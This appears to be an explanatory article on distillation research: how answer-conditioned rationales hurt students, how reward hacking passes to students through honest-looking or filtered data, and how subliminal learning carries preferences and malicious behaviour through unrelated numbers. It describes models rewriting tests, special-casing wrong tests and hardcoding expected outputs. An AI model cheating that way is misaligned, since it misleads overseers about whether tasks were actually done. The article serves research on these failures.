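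Differences other than the early answer can also matter. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues showed a model a full worked solution rather than just the answer. They then trained one copy of the model on 800 correct responses written with the solution and another on 800 correct responses written without it. The first scored 65.5% on MATH-500 and the second 90.9%.

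They attribute the difference to lost expressions of doubt. In a related sample, responses written without a solution contained an average of 182.5 words such as "wait" and "maybe", while those written with one contained 8.8. When they penalised such words during reinforcement learning, accuracy fell, though by less. Length could also explain the difference, because the training responses written with a solution were about a sixth as long as the others and the fine-tuning test did not control for length. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that has read the solution has little reason to express doubt.

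### Other students, other teachers and code

The penalty also appeared when the teacher and student were different models. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 points when it trained on answer-conditioned rationales from a Nemotron teacher and 10.2 points when it trained on those from a GLM teacher. The evidence for smaller students is weaker. Qwen3-1.7B lost an average of 6.9 points when it trained on answer-conditioned rationales from Qwen3-8B, but the penalties in the three runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points.

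For programming problems, Lee and colleagues showed the teacher a reference program and kept only solutions that passed the tests. The student trained on these solutions scored 58.8% on the benchmark MBPP+, compared with 68.3% for the blind student. It also scored 9.2 points lower on HumanEval+, but that difference was only 1.6 standard errors. A fragment of the reference program appeared in the first fifth of 13.0% of the answer-conditioned rationales and 1.3% of the blind ones.

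The answer-first rate can also help predict the penalty before training. A developer generates a small sample of rationales with and without giving the model the answer, then calculates how much the rate rises when the answer is given. The table covers eight models, each trained on its own rationales. Lee and colleagues predicted the penalty for four of them before evaluating the trained models.

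| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Predicted penalty | Actual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | −0.2 | – | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | 9.3 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 11.0 | – | 7.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 10.1 | 12.2 |
| Nemotron 8B | 17.9 | 17.4 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | – | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 24.4 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | – | 29.2 |

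The correlation between the rise and the penalty is 0.96, but with only eight models, the margin of error is wide (0.79 to 0.99). The researchers excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, whose rate rose by 45.5 points. The predicted penalty was 47.4 points, but both of its students broke down and scored below 5%, so there was no meaningful penalty to compare with the prediction.

### Why the correctness filter passes these rationales

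Every rationale in both of the main training sets had a correct final answer, so a correctness filter could not tell the sets apart.

The filter does offer some protection when the teacher works blind. Let *q* be the question, *a*\* the right answer and π the teacher's probabilities. The rationales that survive then follow the distribution

$$P(p \mid q, \text{correct}) = \frac{\pi(p \mid q)\,\pi(a^* \mid q, p)}{\pi(a^* \mid q)}$$

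When a rationale states a guess and never revises it, the correctness filter keeps it only if the guess is right. If a problem has a thousand equally likely answers, the filter removes 999 of every 1,000 such rationales. It removes none of them if the prompt contains the answer, because the stated answer is then always right.

The protection is weaker for questions with few possible answers, since a random guess on a yes/no question is right half the time. Zelikman and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their method and call filtering out bad reasoning in such cases an open problem.

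### HEAL's suspicion ratio

In HEAL, Zhang and colleagues use answer-conditioned rationales but try to remove the bad ones. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, first attempts 919 competition problems without help. For hard problems, it tries again with the answer in the prompt. For the hardest, HEAL finds the step in the first third of a failed attempt where the teacher's uncertainty rises most, and the teacher continues from just before that step with the answer as a hint. These two kinds of assistance produced about 39% of the final dataset.

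The filter looks for a step that is surprising in itself but makes the answer almost certain. For step *s*ₜ and answer *a*, the suspicion ratio is

$$R_t = \frac{\text{PPL}(s_t \mid q, s_{<t})}{\text{NLL}(a \mid q, s_{\le t}) + 0.01}$$

The numerator is the perplexity of the step, which is high when the teacher assigns the step a low probability. The denominator contains the negative log-probability of the answer after the step. A step with a perplexity of 2 that leaves the answer with a probability of 10% has a ratio of about 0.9, while a step with a perplexity of 5 that raises the probability to 99% has a ratio of about 250. HEAL ignores the last two steps, where the answer should appear, scores each rationale by its highest remaining ratio, and discards the top 20%.

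Without this filter, a 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy fell from 54.0% to 42.1% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and from 90.6% to 88.5% on MATH-500. Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to check samples of 30 rationales for invalid or answer-driven reasoning. Among rationales written with the answer in the prompt, it flagged 5 before filtering and 2 afterwards. Among the repaired attempts, it flagged 8 before filtering and 3 afterwards.

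These samples are small, and the filter also removes good reasoning. GPT-5.4 judged 13 of 30 discarded rationales acceptable. One possible reason is that the denominator is also tiny when a teacher properly derives the answer and then checks it.

Students trained with HEAL outperformed students trained on blind rationales from the same sampling budget, by an average of 7.8 points for the 14-billion-parameter student. This does not contradict Lee and colleagues. HEAL's hints went to problems the teacher had mostly failed, and this student had scored only 19% on AIME 2024 before training, so it had much room to improve. The repaired rationales also began with reasoning the teacher had written blind. HEAL does not compare hinted and blind rationales for the same problems.

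### Planting a wrong answer

Another way to test whether a teacher depends on the answer in its prompt is to replace that answer with a wrong one. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Student, Many Teachers* with multiple-choice questions in science and biology, and counted how often the teacher's reasoning ended at the planted answer.

The teacher followed the wrong answer planted in its prompt on 59.1% of 44 science questions and 62.5% of 40 biology questions. It would have made those same mistakes by chance about 13% and 14% of the time. A second teacher, trained on the task and shown no answer in its prompt, matched the planted answer 15.9% and 12.5% of the time. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be noise. Ma and colleagues did not test mathematics, where they expect the problem to be worst.

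The probe suggests that if a dataset contains a wrong label, such a teacher will often write a justification for it. A correctness filter would keep the justification, because it checks the answer against the same wrong label.

Ma and colleagues studied on-policy self-distillation, in which the student writes its own solution and a copy of the same model that sees extra information gives feedback on each token. Here too, information that helps the teacher solve a problem may not help it teach. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, the teacher solved 95.9% of problems within eight attempts when it saw a full solution, up from 76.4% without one. The student trained with this teacher scored 56% on AIME 2025, below the 66% baseline without such information. Some students wrote phrases such as "the given solution" even though they had received only a question.

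*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested guidance from a teacher that had been given the solution, at points where an attempt had gone wrong. Letting this teacher choose how to continue raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 80.5% to 79.3%.

### Multiple-choice questions and disease prediction

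Lee and colleagues found no penalty on multiple-choice tests. The student trained on answer-conditioned rationales scored 2.6 points higher than the blind student on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.8 points lower on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that the harm is limited to tasks where the model must derive an answer rather than select one.

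*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with that. The task is to predict, yes or no, whether a patient with a given medical history will be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. The researchers gave a language model each history with its correct label and had it write a rationale. They then trained student models either to write the rationale before the prediction or to give the prediction alone.

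They scored the students by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen future patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen control. Random guessing gives 0.5. Over 504 combinations of training and decoding settings, students trained only on labels averaged 0.734, while those trained on the two styles of rationale averaged about 0.60.

Poor rationales do not explain the loss. A clinical expert rated a sample of the rationales highly for medical accuracy and for keeping to the patient's record. When Su and colleagues added five worked examples with such rationales to the prompts of untrained models, the average ROC-AUC rose from 0.563 to 0.648.

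The two studies made different comparisons:

| | Lee and colleagues, multiple-choice tests | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the training rationales | Mathematics | The prediction task itself |
| Answer-conditioned rationales compared with | Blind rationales | No rationales |
| Effect | None detectable | ROC-AUC about 0.13 lower |

The results are therefore compatible. Lee and colleagues showed that a habit learned from mathematics did no measurable harm on multiple-choice questions, but they did not train a student on answer-conditioned rationales for such questions. Their conclusion about tasks that require selection is therefore broader than their experiment supports.

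Su and colleagues did not train any students on rationales the teacher wrote without seeing the label, so they cannot separate the effect of showing the teacher the label from the effect of having students write any rationale before answering. Shi and colleagues' students also lost accuracy when they wrote a rationale before choosing a label. Adding the missing comparison would be hard here because nobody can reliably predict dementia from these records, and keeping only the rationales that reach the correct label would favour patients with typical histories.

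When the student gave its prediction before writing the same rationale, rather than after, ROC-AUC rose from 0.738 to 0.814 for one model and from 0.676 to 0.788 for another. Both new scores were slightly above those from label-only training. The rationale text was therefore harmless when the prediction did not depend on it.

Su and colleagues suggest that a teacher given the label writes a rationale to explain a known outcome, while the student has to write its rationale without the label. In one of their examples, the rationale begins with the statement that the patient has several factors that plausibly precede dementia. The teacher could write this because it had been given the diagnosis, but a student that begins the same way has largely made its prediction in the first sentence.

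A student that has committed to an answer may give only very high or very low risks, which could lower its ROC-AUC even if its yes/no decisions were as good. The error counts for the best model of each kind suggest that this is part of the explanation. Their ROC-AUCs were 0.849 and 0.698, a difference of 0.15. Reducing their outputs to yes or no gives about 0.72 and 0.64, so a little over half of the difference remains. The model trained on rationales also made wrong decisions, including 86 false alarms, compared with 26 for the other model.

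### A shortcut the teacher does not need to have

In the mathematics experiments, the shortcut is to state an answer and then argue for it. This always works in the training data because the prompt supplied the right answer, but it fails when the student has to supply the answer itself, unless the problem is easy enough for it to guess correctly.

Comparing how the two students' accuracy changes from easy to hard problems therefore gives a rough estimate of inheritance. From the easiest to the second-hardest level of MATH-500, the accuracy of the student trained on answer-conditioned rationales fell by 21.1 points, while the blind student's rose by 0.3, so the estimate is 21.4 points. The blind student is a good comparison because it started from the same model and trained on the same problems, with rationales from the same teacher.

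The lexical overlap heuristic would be a fault in the teacher's own reasoning, and a test such as HANS could reveal it. Here the teacher reasons well when it works alone, as the blind student's scores show, but it passes on a way of writing that depends on information the student will never have. Testing the teacher on unseen problems would not reveal this. A developer would have to compare what the teacher writes with and without the answer, or know which prompt produced the data.

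## Correct solutions whose reasoning considers cheating

Other parts of a teacher's prompt, besides a known answer, can also shape its reasoning. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) told a teacher to pass the tests on programming problems even if that meant cheating. They discarded every solution that cheated, removed the instruction from the prompts, and trained a student on the rest. The student then cheated more than it had before training.

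### Reward hacking as a shortcut

Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means passing the check that earns the reward without doing the task. Specification gaming, an older and broader term, is behaviour that meets the literal wording of an objective but not its purpose (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020).

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a model had to write a function that finds the largest number below *n* that divides *n* evenly. The visible tests used only 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and the model wrote a function that always returns 1. This is a shortcut in the sense used here because it passes the visible tests but fails on other inputs, such as 10. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) similarly labels a response a hack if it earns the reward while a loophole exists but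 fails once the researchers remove the loophole.

Failure on new inputs does not prove cheating, because genuine attempts at a solution can also have bugs. Khalifa and colleagues describe a program that passed its visible tests with a sensible general method but missed a boundary condition, and they do not count it as a hack.

Definitions of a hack also differ on whether intent counts. *SimHack* (2026) counts a working program as a hack if it shows an intention to hack. Azarbal and colleagues judged only the final code, so their training set could contain no hacks by their definition and still include reasoning about hacking.

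### Honest solutions written under a prompt to cheat

Each problem in their experiment came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. An honest program therefore fails a test, and a program that passes them all has to include a special case for the wrong one. The procedure had three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote a rationale and a program for each problem. A system prompt told it to make sure it passed the tests, even by special-casing, or it would get no reward. It cheated 28% of the time, according to a language model that judged the programs.
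2. From ten attempts at each problem, the researchers kept one honest attempt at random. They dropped the problem if all ten attempts cheated.
3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on the resulting 146 examples, with the system prompt removed.

They call this re-contextualization because the student sees the text in a different context from the one the teacher wrote it in. As a control, they trained another copy of the model on honest solutions with the system prompt left in place. They tested both models on new problems of the same kind, with and without the prompt.

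The control cheated less than the untrained model, as one would expect after training on honest solutions. The re-contextualized model cheated significantly more.

The rationales help explain why. About half of the 146 in the training set mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. When Azarbal drew ten at random, she judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

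One of the suspicious examples involved a function that returns the largest of three numbers. A test wrongly expected 10 when one of the numbers was 30. In the rationale, the teacher model proposed returning the first number in some cases to satisfy the test, but the program it wrote returned the largest number. Running the program or reading only the code gives no grounds for filtering out this example.

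### How honest examples could teach cheating

Azarbal and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning about hacks makes a model hack more. Suppose a share *m* of a model's rationales aim at passing the tests. If the model cheats at rate *h*₁ after such a rationale and at rate *h*₀ after any other, then

$$P(\text{cheat}) = m\,h_1 + (1-m)\,h_0$$

Training on honest solutions should lower the rate of cheating both when the model's reasoning considers cheating (*h*₁) and when it doesn't (*h*₀), but the rationales can raise how often it considers cheating (*m*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that *m* is 5% before training, *h*₁ is 60% and *h*₀ is 5%, so the model cheats 7.8% of the time. If training raises *m* to 32% but lowers *h*₁ to 40% and *h*₀ to 3%, the model cheats 14.8% of the time. One commenter on the post suggested that *m* might change most because the model may be much less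 strongly disposed to reason in a particular way than to give a particular final answer, so the same amount of training changes the reasoning more.

This account also fits the results of training other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's text. GPT-4o cheated more after re-contextualized training, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot before it, cheated less. If a model already aims at passing the tests in 60% of its rationales, training it on a set where only 32% of rationales have that aim should lower *m*. All of these models still cheated more after re-contextualized training than after training with the system prompt left in.

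This explanation assumes that the student's program follows from its rationale. Some of the students described earlier ignored their rationales, so a rise in *m* would not have mattered for them. Nobody measured *m*, *h*₁ or *h*₀ here, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

Turner sees the result as support for his view that training strengthens the computations that produced the rewarded output, not only the output itself. A commenter replied that this conflates two claims. Training on a line of reasoning clearly makes a model more likely to write that reasoning again. But the student learns whatever makes the text easiest to predict, which need not be the computation that originally produced it. The experiment supports the first claim but does not show whether the student learns the original computation.

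Another commenter found the result less surprising because developers already train models on text written under a special prompt so that the models behave as if the prompt were always there. On this view, the prompt to cheat affects everything the teacher writes, including its honest solutions, so filtering out the worst examples removes only part of the prompt's influence. The same argument could apply to answer-conditioned rationales, where the developer also deletes part of the prompt before training.

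#### Selection of problems

Filtering could also have changed which problems the student saw. If it removed the problems where cheating is tempting, the student would have learned to talk about tests mainly on problems where cheating makes little sense. Taking the best of ten attempts limits this effect. If the teacher cheats on half of its attempts at a problem, the chance that it cheats on all ten is about 0.1%. Even if it cheats on 90% of them, the problem stays in the data about 65% of the time. The filter therefore removed mainly the problems on which the teacher almost always cheated.

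#### Filtering the rationales

If student models learn the habit from the reasoning, removing suspicious rationales should weaken the effect. The commenter who raised the selection problem gave an 80% chance that removing every rationale that stated an intention to pass the tests would at least halve the effect in other models. Azarbal predicted that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. According to a comment on a related later experiment, stricter filters on the reasoning reduced the unwanted behaviour in that experiment but did not eliminate it.

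Any effect that remains after filtering could come from subtler wording or from a hidden statistical signal. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), for example, a language model checked 1,200 filtered training examples and removed only one, and the students' unsafe behaviour did not decline. Azarbal and colleagues argue that a hidden signal would not carry over to a different base model, so the results with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models suggest that the visible reasoning causes at least part of the effect. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, the model that wrote the text, as expected if a hidden signal also contributed.

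Two further controls would better separate these explanations. One student could train on the programs without the rationales, and another on rationales that a different model had reworded to remove any mention of tests. Commenters proposed both, and Azarbal agreed they would be valuable.

#### Missed cheats and a small dataset

Azarbal read many of the examples, searched the rationales for words such as "test" and "incorrect", and found two or three special-cased programs that the judge had missed. She removed them, but a few others may have remained. Three would be about 2% of the 146 examples.

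Two findings give reason to doubt that missed cheats explain the result. The researchers first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model chose between an honest program and a special-cased one, so no judge was needed. In the control, cheating fell after training on honest solutions with the prompt left in, although the same judge had screened those solutions. The size of the effect is less certain, since the training set had only 146 examples and the experiment covered only one kind of programming task.

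Azarbal and colleagues also report that re-contextualized training on honest solutions produced nearly as much cheating as standard training on only cheating solutions. A commenter pointed out that this comparison is misleading because the standard training kept the prompt that encouraged cheating, so the model could learn to cheat only when encouraged to. When the researchers removed the prompt and trained on cheating solutions, the model cheated the most.

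### A few cheats among thousands of honest solutions

Khalifa and colleagues studied the more familiar problem of cheating solutions that get past the filter. Their task is based on the game Countdown, in which a player combines numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the solution, and a second file with the test. It must return both files, so it can either solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test to always pass.

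This setup makes cheating easy to measure. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the solution is right for the original puzzle. The hacking rate is then

$$P(R_{\text{proxy}} = 1,\; R_{\text{true}} = 0)$$

The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, occasionally cheated without encouragement when it could not find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues filtered its attempts by the proxy reward, as a developer without access to the true reward would have to. About 1.2% of the 15,599 attempts that passed, fewer than 200, were cheats.

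Students trained on this text almost never cheated at first. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a student tries new puzzles and earns the proxy reward plus a small reward for correct formatting. The table shows how often they cheated afterward.

| Model | Without the teacher's text | After training on the teacher's text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Almost never | Over 96% |
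| Qwen3-8B | Almost never | Over 96% |
| Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B | Almost never | Under 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Almost never | Almost never |

The two 96% models also got worse at solving the puzzles honestly. A developer who tested them right after distillation would have found almost no cheating, because the habit became visible only once reinforcement learning rewarded it.

The best evidence of inheritance comes from a second Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct student, which Khalifa and colleagues trained the same way after removing the cheats from the teacher's text. Its hacking rate stayed near zero, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles. Because the two students differed only in whether their data included the cheats, those few examples account for nearly all of the difference between them.

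The student may also have learned the teacher's method of cheating. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated, it almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target to a number it could reach. But the two models differ in size, so the teacher's text may not be the only reason for the difference in method.

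#### How many cheats it takes

In a separate test, Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. After reinforcement learning, Llama-3.2-3B cheated about 80% of the time at every level, though it took longer to start cheating at 5%. When 5% of the examples were cheats, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B cheated about 40% of the time and Qwen2.5-3B about 19%. At the two higher levels, both cheated 45–52% of the time.

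The share of cheats in the training data seems to matter more than their number. In the 5% condition, Llama-3.2-3B was trained on 100 cheats and then cheated about 80% of the time. In the main experiment, it was trained on nearly twice as many cheats, mixed with more than 15,000 honest examples, and cheated less than 20% of the time. The two experiments also differed in the total amount of training, so this comparison is only suggestive.

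Honest examples may even protect a model from learning to cheat. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached a hacking rate of about 60% through reinforcement learning without a teacher, compared with 19% after training on data that was 95% honest. Whether a student later cheats also depends on the training method. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reused the Countdown task with demonstrations, 10% of which were cheats. Its method adds a second model, a discriminator, to keep the student's files similar to the demonstrations during reinforcement learning. The student rarely cheated and solved nearly as many puzzles as one trained on the true reward.

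#### Cheating on other tasks

The hacking also spread to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues used a language model to look for hacks among programs that passed the visible tests on the HumanEval benchmark. The share flagged as hacks rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after both stages of training, and from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On harder problems from LeetCode, the rates after training were 14% and 10%, respectively.

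In these hacks, the models wrote the expected outputs of the visible tests into their programs, whereas the hacks in the teacher's text involved rewriting the tests. The models had apparently learned something more general than one trick, although the close resemblance between the HumanEval and Countdown prompts may have helped the habit carry over.

### Why filtering worked in one case and failed in the other

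Removing the cheats solved the problem in Countdown-Code but not in the experiment by Azarbal and colleagues. The teachers' prompts probably explain much of the difference. The Countdown-Code teacher, o4-mini, was not told to cheat and did so when it couldn't find a real solution, so when it did find one, it would have had little need to discuss rewriting the test. The other teacher, GPT-4o-mini, was instructed to pass the tests on every problem, and its reasoning for many honest solutions discussed how to do that. Khalifa and colleagues did not analyse the rationales that remained after filtering in Countdown-Code, so this explanation needs testing.

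The information available to the filters also differed. Khalifa and colleagues could identify every cheat by checking the solution against the original puzzle. Even a perfectly accurate check of the final program would have missed the max-of-three rationale, because its program was correct.

Khalifa and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which is almost the reverse of re-contextualization. During reinforcement learning, they used the prompt to tell the model about the loophole, and it cheated nearly 100% of the time. When they removed that part of the prompt at test time, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B almost stopped cheating. A prompt that mentions cheating can thus make the cheating depend on that prompt. Azarbal and colleagues' student had no such prompt to associate with its teacher's talk of tests.

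## Preferences passed on through unrelated data

The rationales in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment mentioned the tests, so a careful reader could have found some of the text that taught the student to cheat. In April 2026, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a student can also pick up a trait from text with no visible connection to it. They call this subliminal learning.

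### The owl experiment

Their main experiment is the cat experiment described earlier, with owls instead of cats. The researchers prompt the teacher to love owls, have it continue lists of numbers, and discard every response that departs from the requested format. They then train the student, a copy of the same model without the prompt, on the remaining lists and ask it to name its favourite animal.

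According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students trained on a teacher's numbers named owls more than 60% of the time, against a baseline of about 12%. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or simple mathematical steps instead of numbers, so rationales can carry it too.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two open models in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. The table shows how often each model named the animal before and after training on the teacher's numbers. The last row instead shows the share of responses that were harmful, using a teacher prompted to be malicious.

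| Trait | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1 | 30.7 | 1.0 | 17.8 |
| Cat | 1.7 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Dog | 10.3 | 28.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tiger | 7.9 | 16.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Whale | 0.6 | 48.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Malicious responses | 0.0 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The effect is unreliable. Llama picked up only the preference for owls, and repeated runs differed widely. For tigers in Qwen, the standard deviation across runs was 25.9 points, larger than the mean.

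*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes two of the original controls. In one, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each response, which eliminated the effect. Shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears, so the student cannot have learned the preference from those frequencies alone. By contrast, Wadhwa and colleagues' scrambled rationales worked almost as well as the originals when they came after the answer. In the other control, Cloud and colleagues looked for the trait by asking language models to judge the data and by placing examples from it in a model's prompt. Neither method detected the trait.

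### Why imitation can transmit an unrelated trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, imitating a teacher on any inputs moves the student toward it. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the argument. The teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's training then changes its weights by Δ. Let *J* be the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the model's outputs for the inputs used in distillation. The teacher's outputs on those inputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

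$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The second expression measures how far the student's step goes in the teacher's direction. It is a squared length times a positive number, so it is never negative, and it is positive whenever the two models' outputs differ. This holds even if the inputs are unrelated to what the teacher learned.

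Suppose a model has two weights, and training the teacher to love owls raised the first by 1 and the second by 2. On a prompt about numbers, each unit of the first weight adds 3 to the output and each unit of the second adds 1, so the teacher's output is 5 higher than the student's. With a learning rate η of 0.01, the student's training step raises its weights by 0.15 and 0.05. Both weights move toward the teacher's values, although the student saw only numbers. If the teacher's change was a small step that reduced some loss, the student's step reduces that loss too.

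The proof assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, and that the changes to both models' weights are small enough for their outputs to change in proportion. It covers only one training step. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. A teacher given only a system prompt still has the same weights as the student, so the theorem does not directly cover the prompted version of the owl experiment.

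Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the argument holds over many steps in a small network. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits with ten of its outputs, while its training ignored three spare ones. The student started from the same weights as the teacher and learned only to match the three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55.3% of real digits correctly, averaged over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

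At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that improved imitation with the direction that improved digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they agreed slightly on 78% of the steps. When the researchers removed this small shared component, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before. The shared component therefore accounted for nearly everything the student had learned about digits.

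*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that less transfers to the student when it has fewer spare outputs to imitate, and that random noise works better than real images because it exercises more of the network.

### How numbers carry a preference

In language models, Liu and colleagues trace the effect to many small differences in probability. For each response *r*, they calculate a preference gap, which is how much more probable the response is with the owl prompt than with neutral prompts:

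$$G(r) = \log P(r \mid \text{owl prompt}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt } k)$$

A list has a gap of about 0.02 if it is 2% more probable with the owl prompt than with every neutral prompt. Individual gaps can be negative, but the average over everything the teacher might write is positive if the owl prompt changes the teacher's responses at all.

Liu and colleagues then measured how far training moved the student in the direction that distinguishes the owl prompt from neutral ones. For single examples, the gap only weakly predicted this movement, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27 across models and traits. When they sorted the examples by gap and trained separate students for 200 steps, the correlations rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. A single list reveals little, but the small effects of many lists add up. Penalizing the movement cut Qwen's preference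 for owls from 30.7% to 1.7% and its malicious responses from 29.5% to 6.4%. Developers can only use such a penalty if they know which trait to look for.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe a similar mechanism in terms of activations, the values a model computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the change that the trait prompt makes to the teacher's activations to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the unprompted model's activations largely reproduces the prompt's effect. When they removed the vector while the prompted teacher wrote its numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. Students trained on numbers from the unaltered prompted teacher developed a similar vector, and undoing that change removed more than half of the preference.

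The vector's effect on the model's stated preference helps predict which preferences will pass to the student. For four of the 16 animals tested in Qwen, including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector did not change the stated preference, and none of those four preferences reached the student. The vector can also affect images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student trained on numbers as the text-reading part of an image generator, which then drew the student's preferred animal more often.

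Hadley and Gultepe disagree in part. Their students imitated a steering vector only when they had used one to create the teacher's preference. Students of prompted teachers acquired the preference without imitating a vector. The two teams built their vectors differently, which could explain some of the disagreement. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to learn a working vector directly from a prompted teacher's numbers, so a single vector may not be the whole mechanism.

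They also tested whether the numbers reflect meaningful associations, such as nine with cats, which are said to have nine lives. If so, adding random noise to the weights of both models should weaken the transfer. Instead, the noise made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. The link between owls and particular lists of numbers therefore seems to depend largely on arbitrary details of a model's weights.

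### When the effect occurs

If the link is an accident of the weights, a student with different weights should learn little from it. Liu and colleagues found this in all six pairings of different models they tested. When trained on numbers from a malicious Qwen teacher, a Qwen student gave malicious responses 45.2% of the time, but Llama and Gemma students did so less than 0.5% of the time.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that transfer between models can still happen when the prompts are broad. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) give an example in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, with a Qwen teacher and a Llama student. The teacher was prompted to love an animal and then answered general instructions and competition mathematics problems. The researchers removed responses that contained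 the animal's name or any of 20 related words, and any others that a language model flagged. After training on the remaining responses, the student still named the animal 34% of the time.

This may be a slightly different phenomenon, because ordinary answers can hint at an animal in ways that keyword filters and a judge miss, and a different model could learn from those hints. Prasanna and colleagues also caution that training may make the animal's name more salient to the student without making the student prefer the animal.

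They wanted the student to gain the teacher's mathematical ability without its preference. Replacing 5%, 10% or 20% of the teacher's data with the student's own text reduced the preference, but it also reduced the gain in mathematics, so it offered no better trade-off. Other changes had different costs:

| Change to the training data | Names the animal | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (16,000 examples, used once) | 34% | 77% |
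| Questions reworded | 22% | 78% |
| Answers reworded in short pieces | 11% | 73% |
| Answers reworded whole | 5% | 53% |
| 1,000 examples, each used 16 times | 2% | About the same |

Repeating a few examples worked best, possibly because the student memorised their wording instead of learning the faint pattern across many examples. Prasanna and colleagues are unsure whether repetition would work for other traits.

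The strength of the teacher's preference and the way the teacher acquires it also matter. In small Pythia models, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the strength of the teacher's preference explained 74% of the variation in students' transfer rankings. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) got transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models, but from teachers with steering vectors in all four. Steered teachers also made students more likely to produce phrases such as "AI is superior to humans", though the probability stayed low.

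Their results also bear on the dispute over whether the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights. According to Morgulis and Hewitt, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the effect disappears when training updates all of a model's weights. They found that it persists under such training when the teacher is steered. The earlier result may therefore reflect the weakness of prompted teachers as well as the training method.

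Data can carry a trait even when the student trained on it shows no sign of that trait. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that would make the original model most likely to write a given dataset. In the standard number experiment, 18 of 20 searches produced a prompt naming the right animal. The method also identified the animal from some datasets that had not affected their students. Changing the training procedure then made some of those students acquire the preference. Searching for the prompt is more informative than reading the data, but it works best with access to the model that wrote the data.

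### What a strict format leaves open

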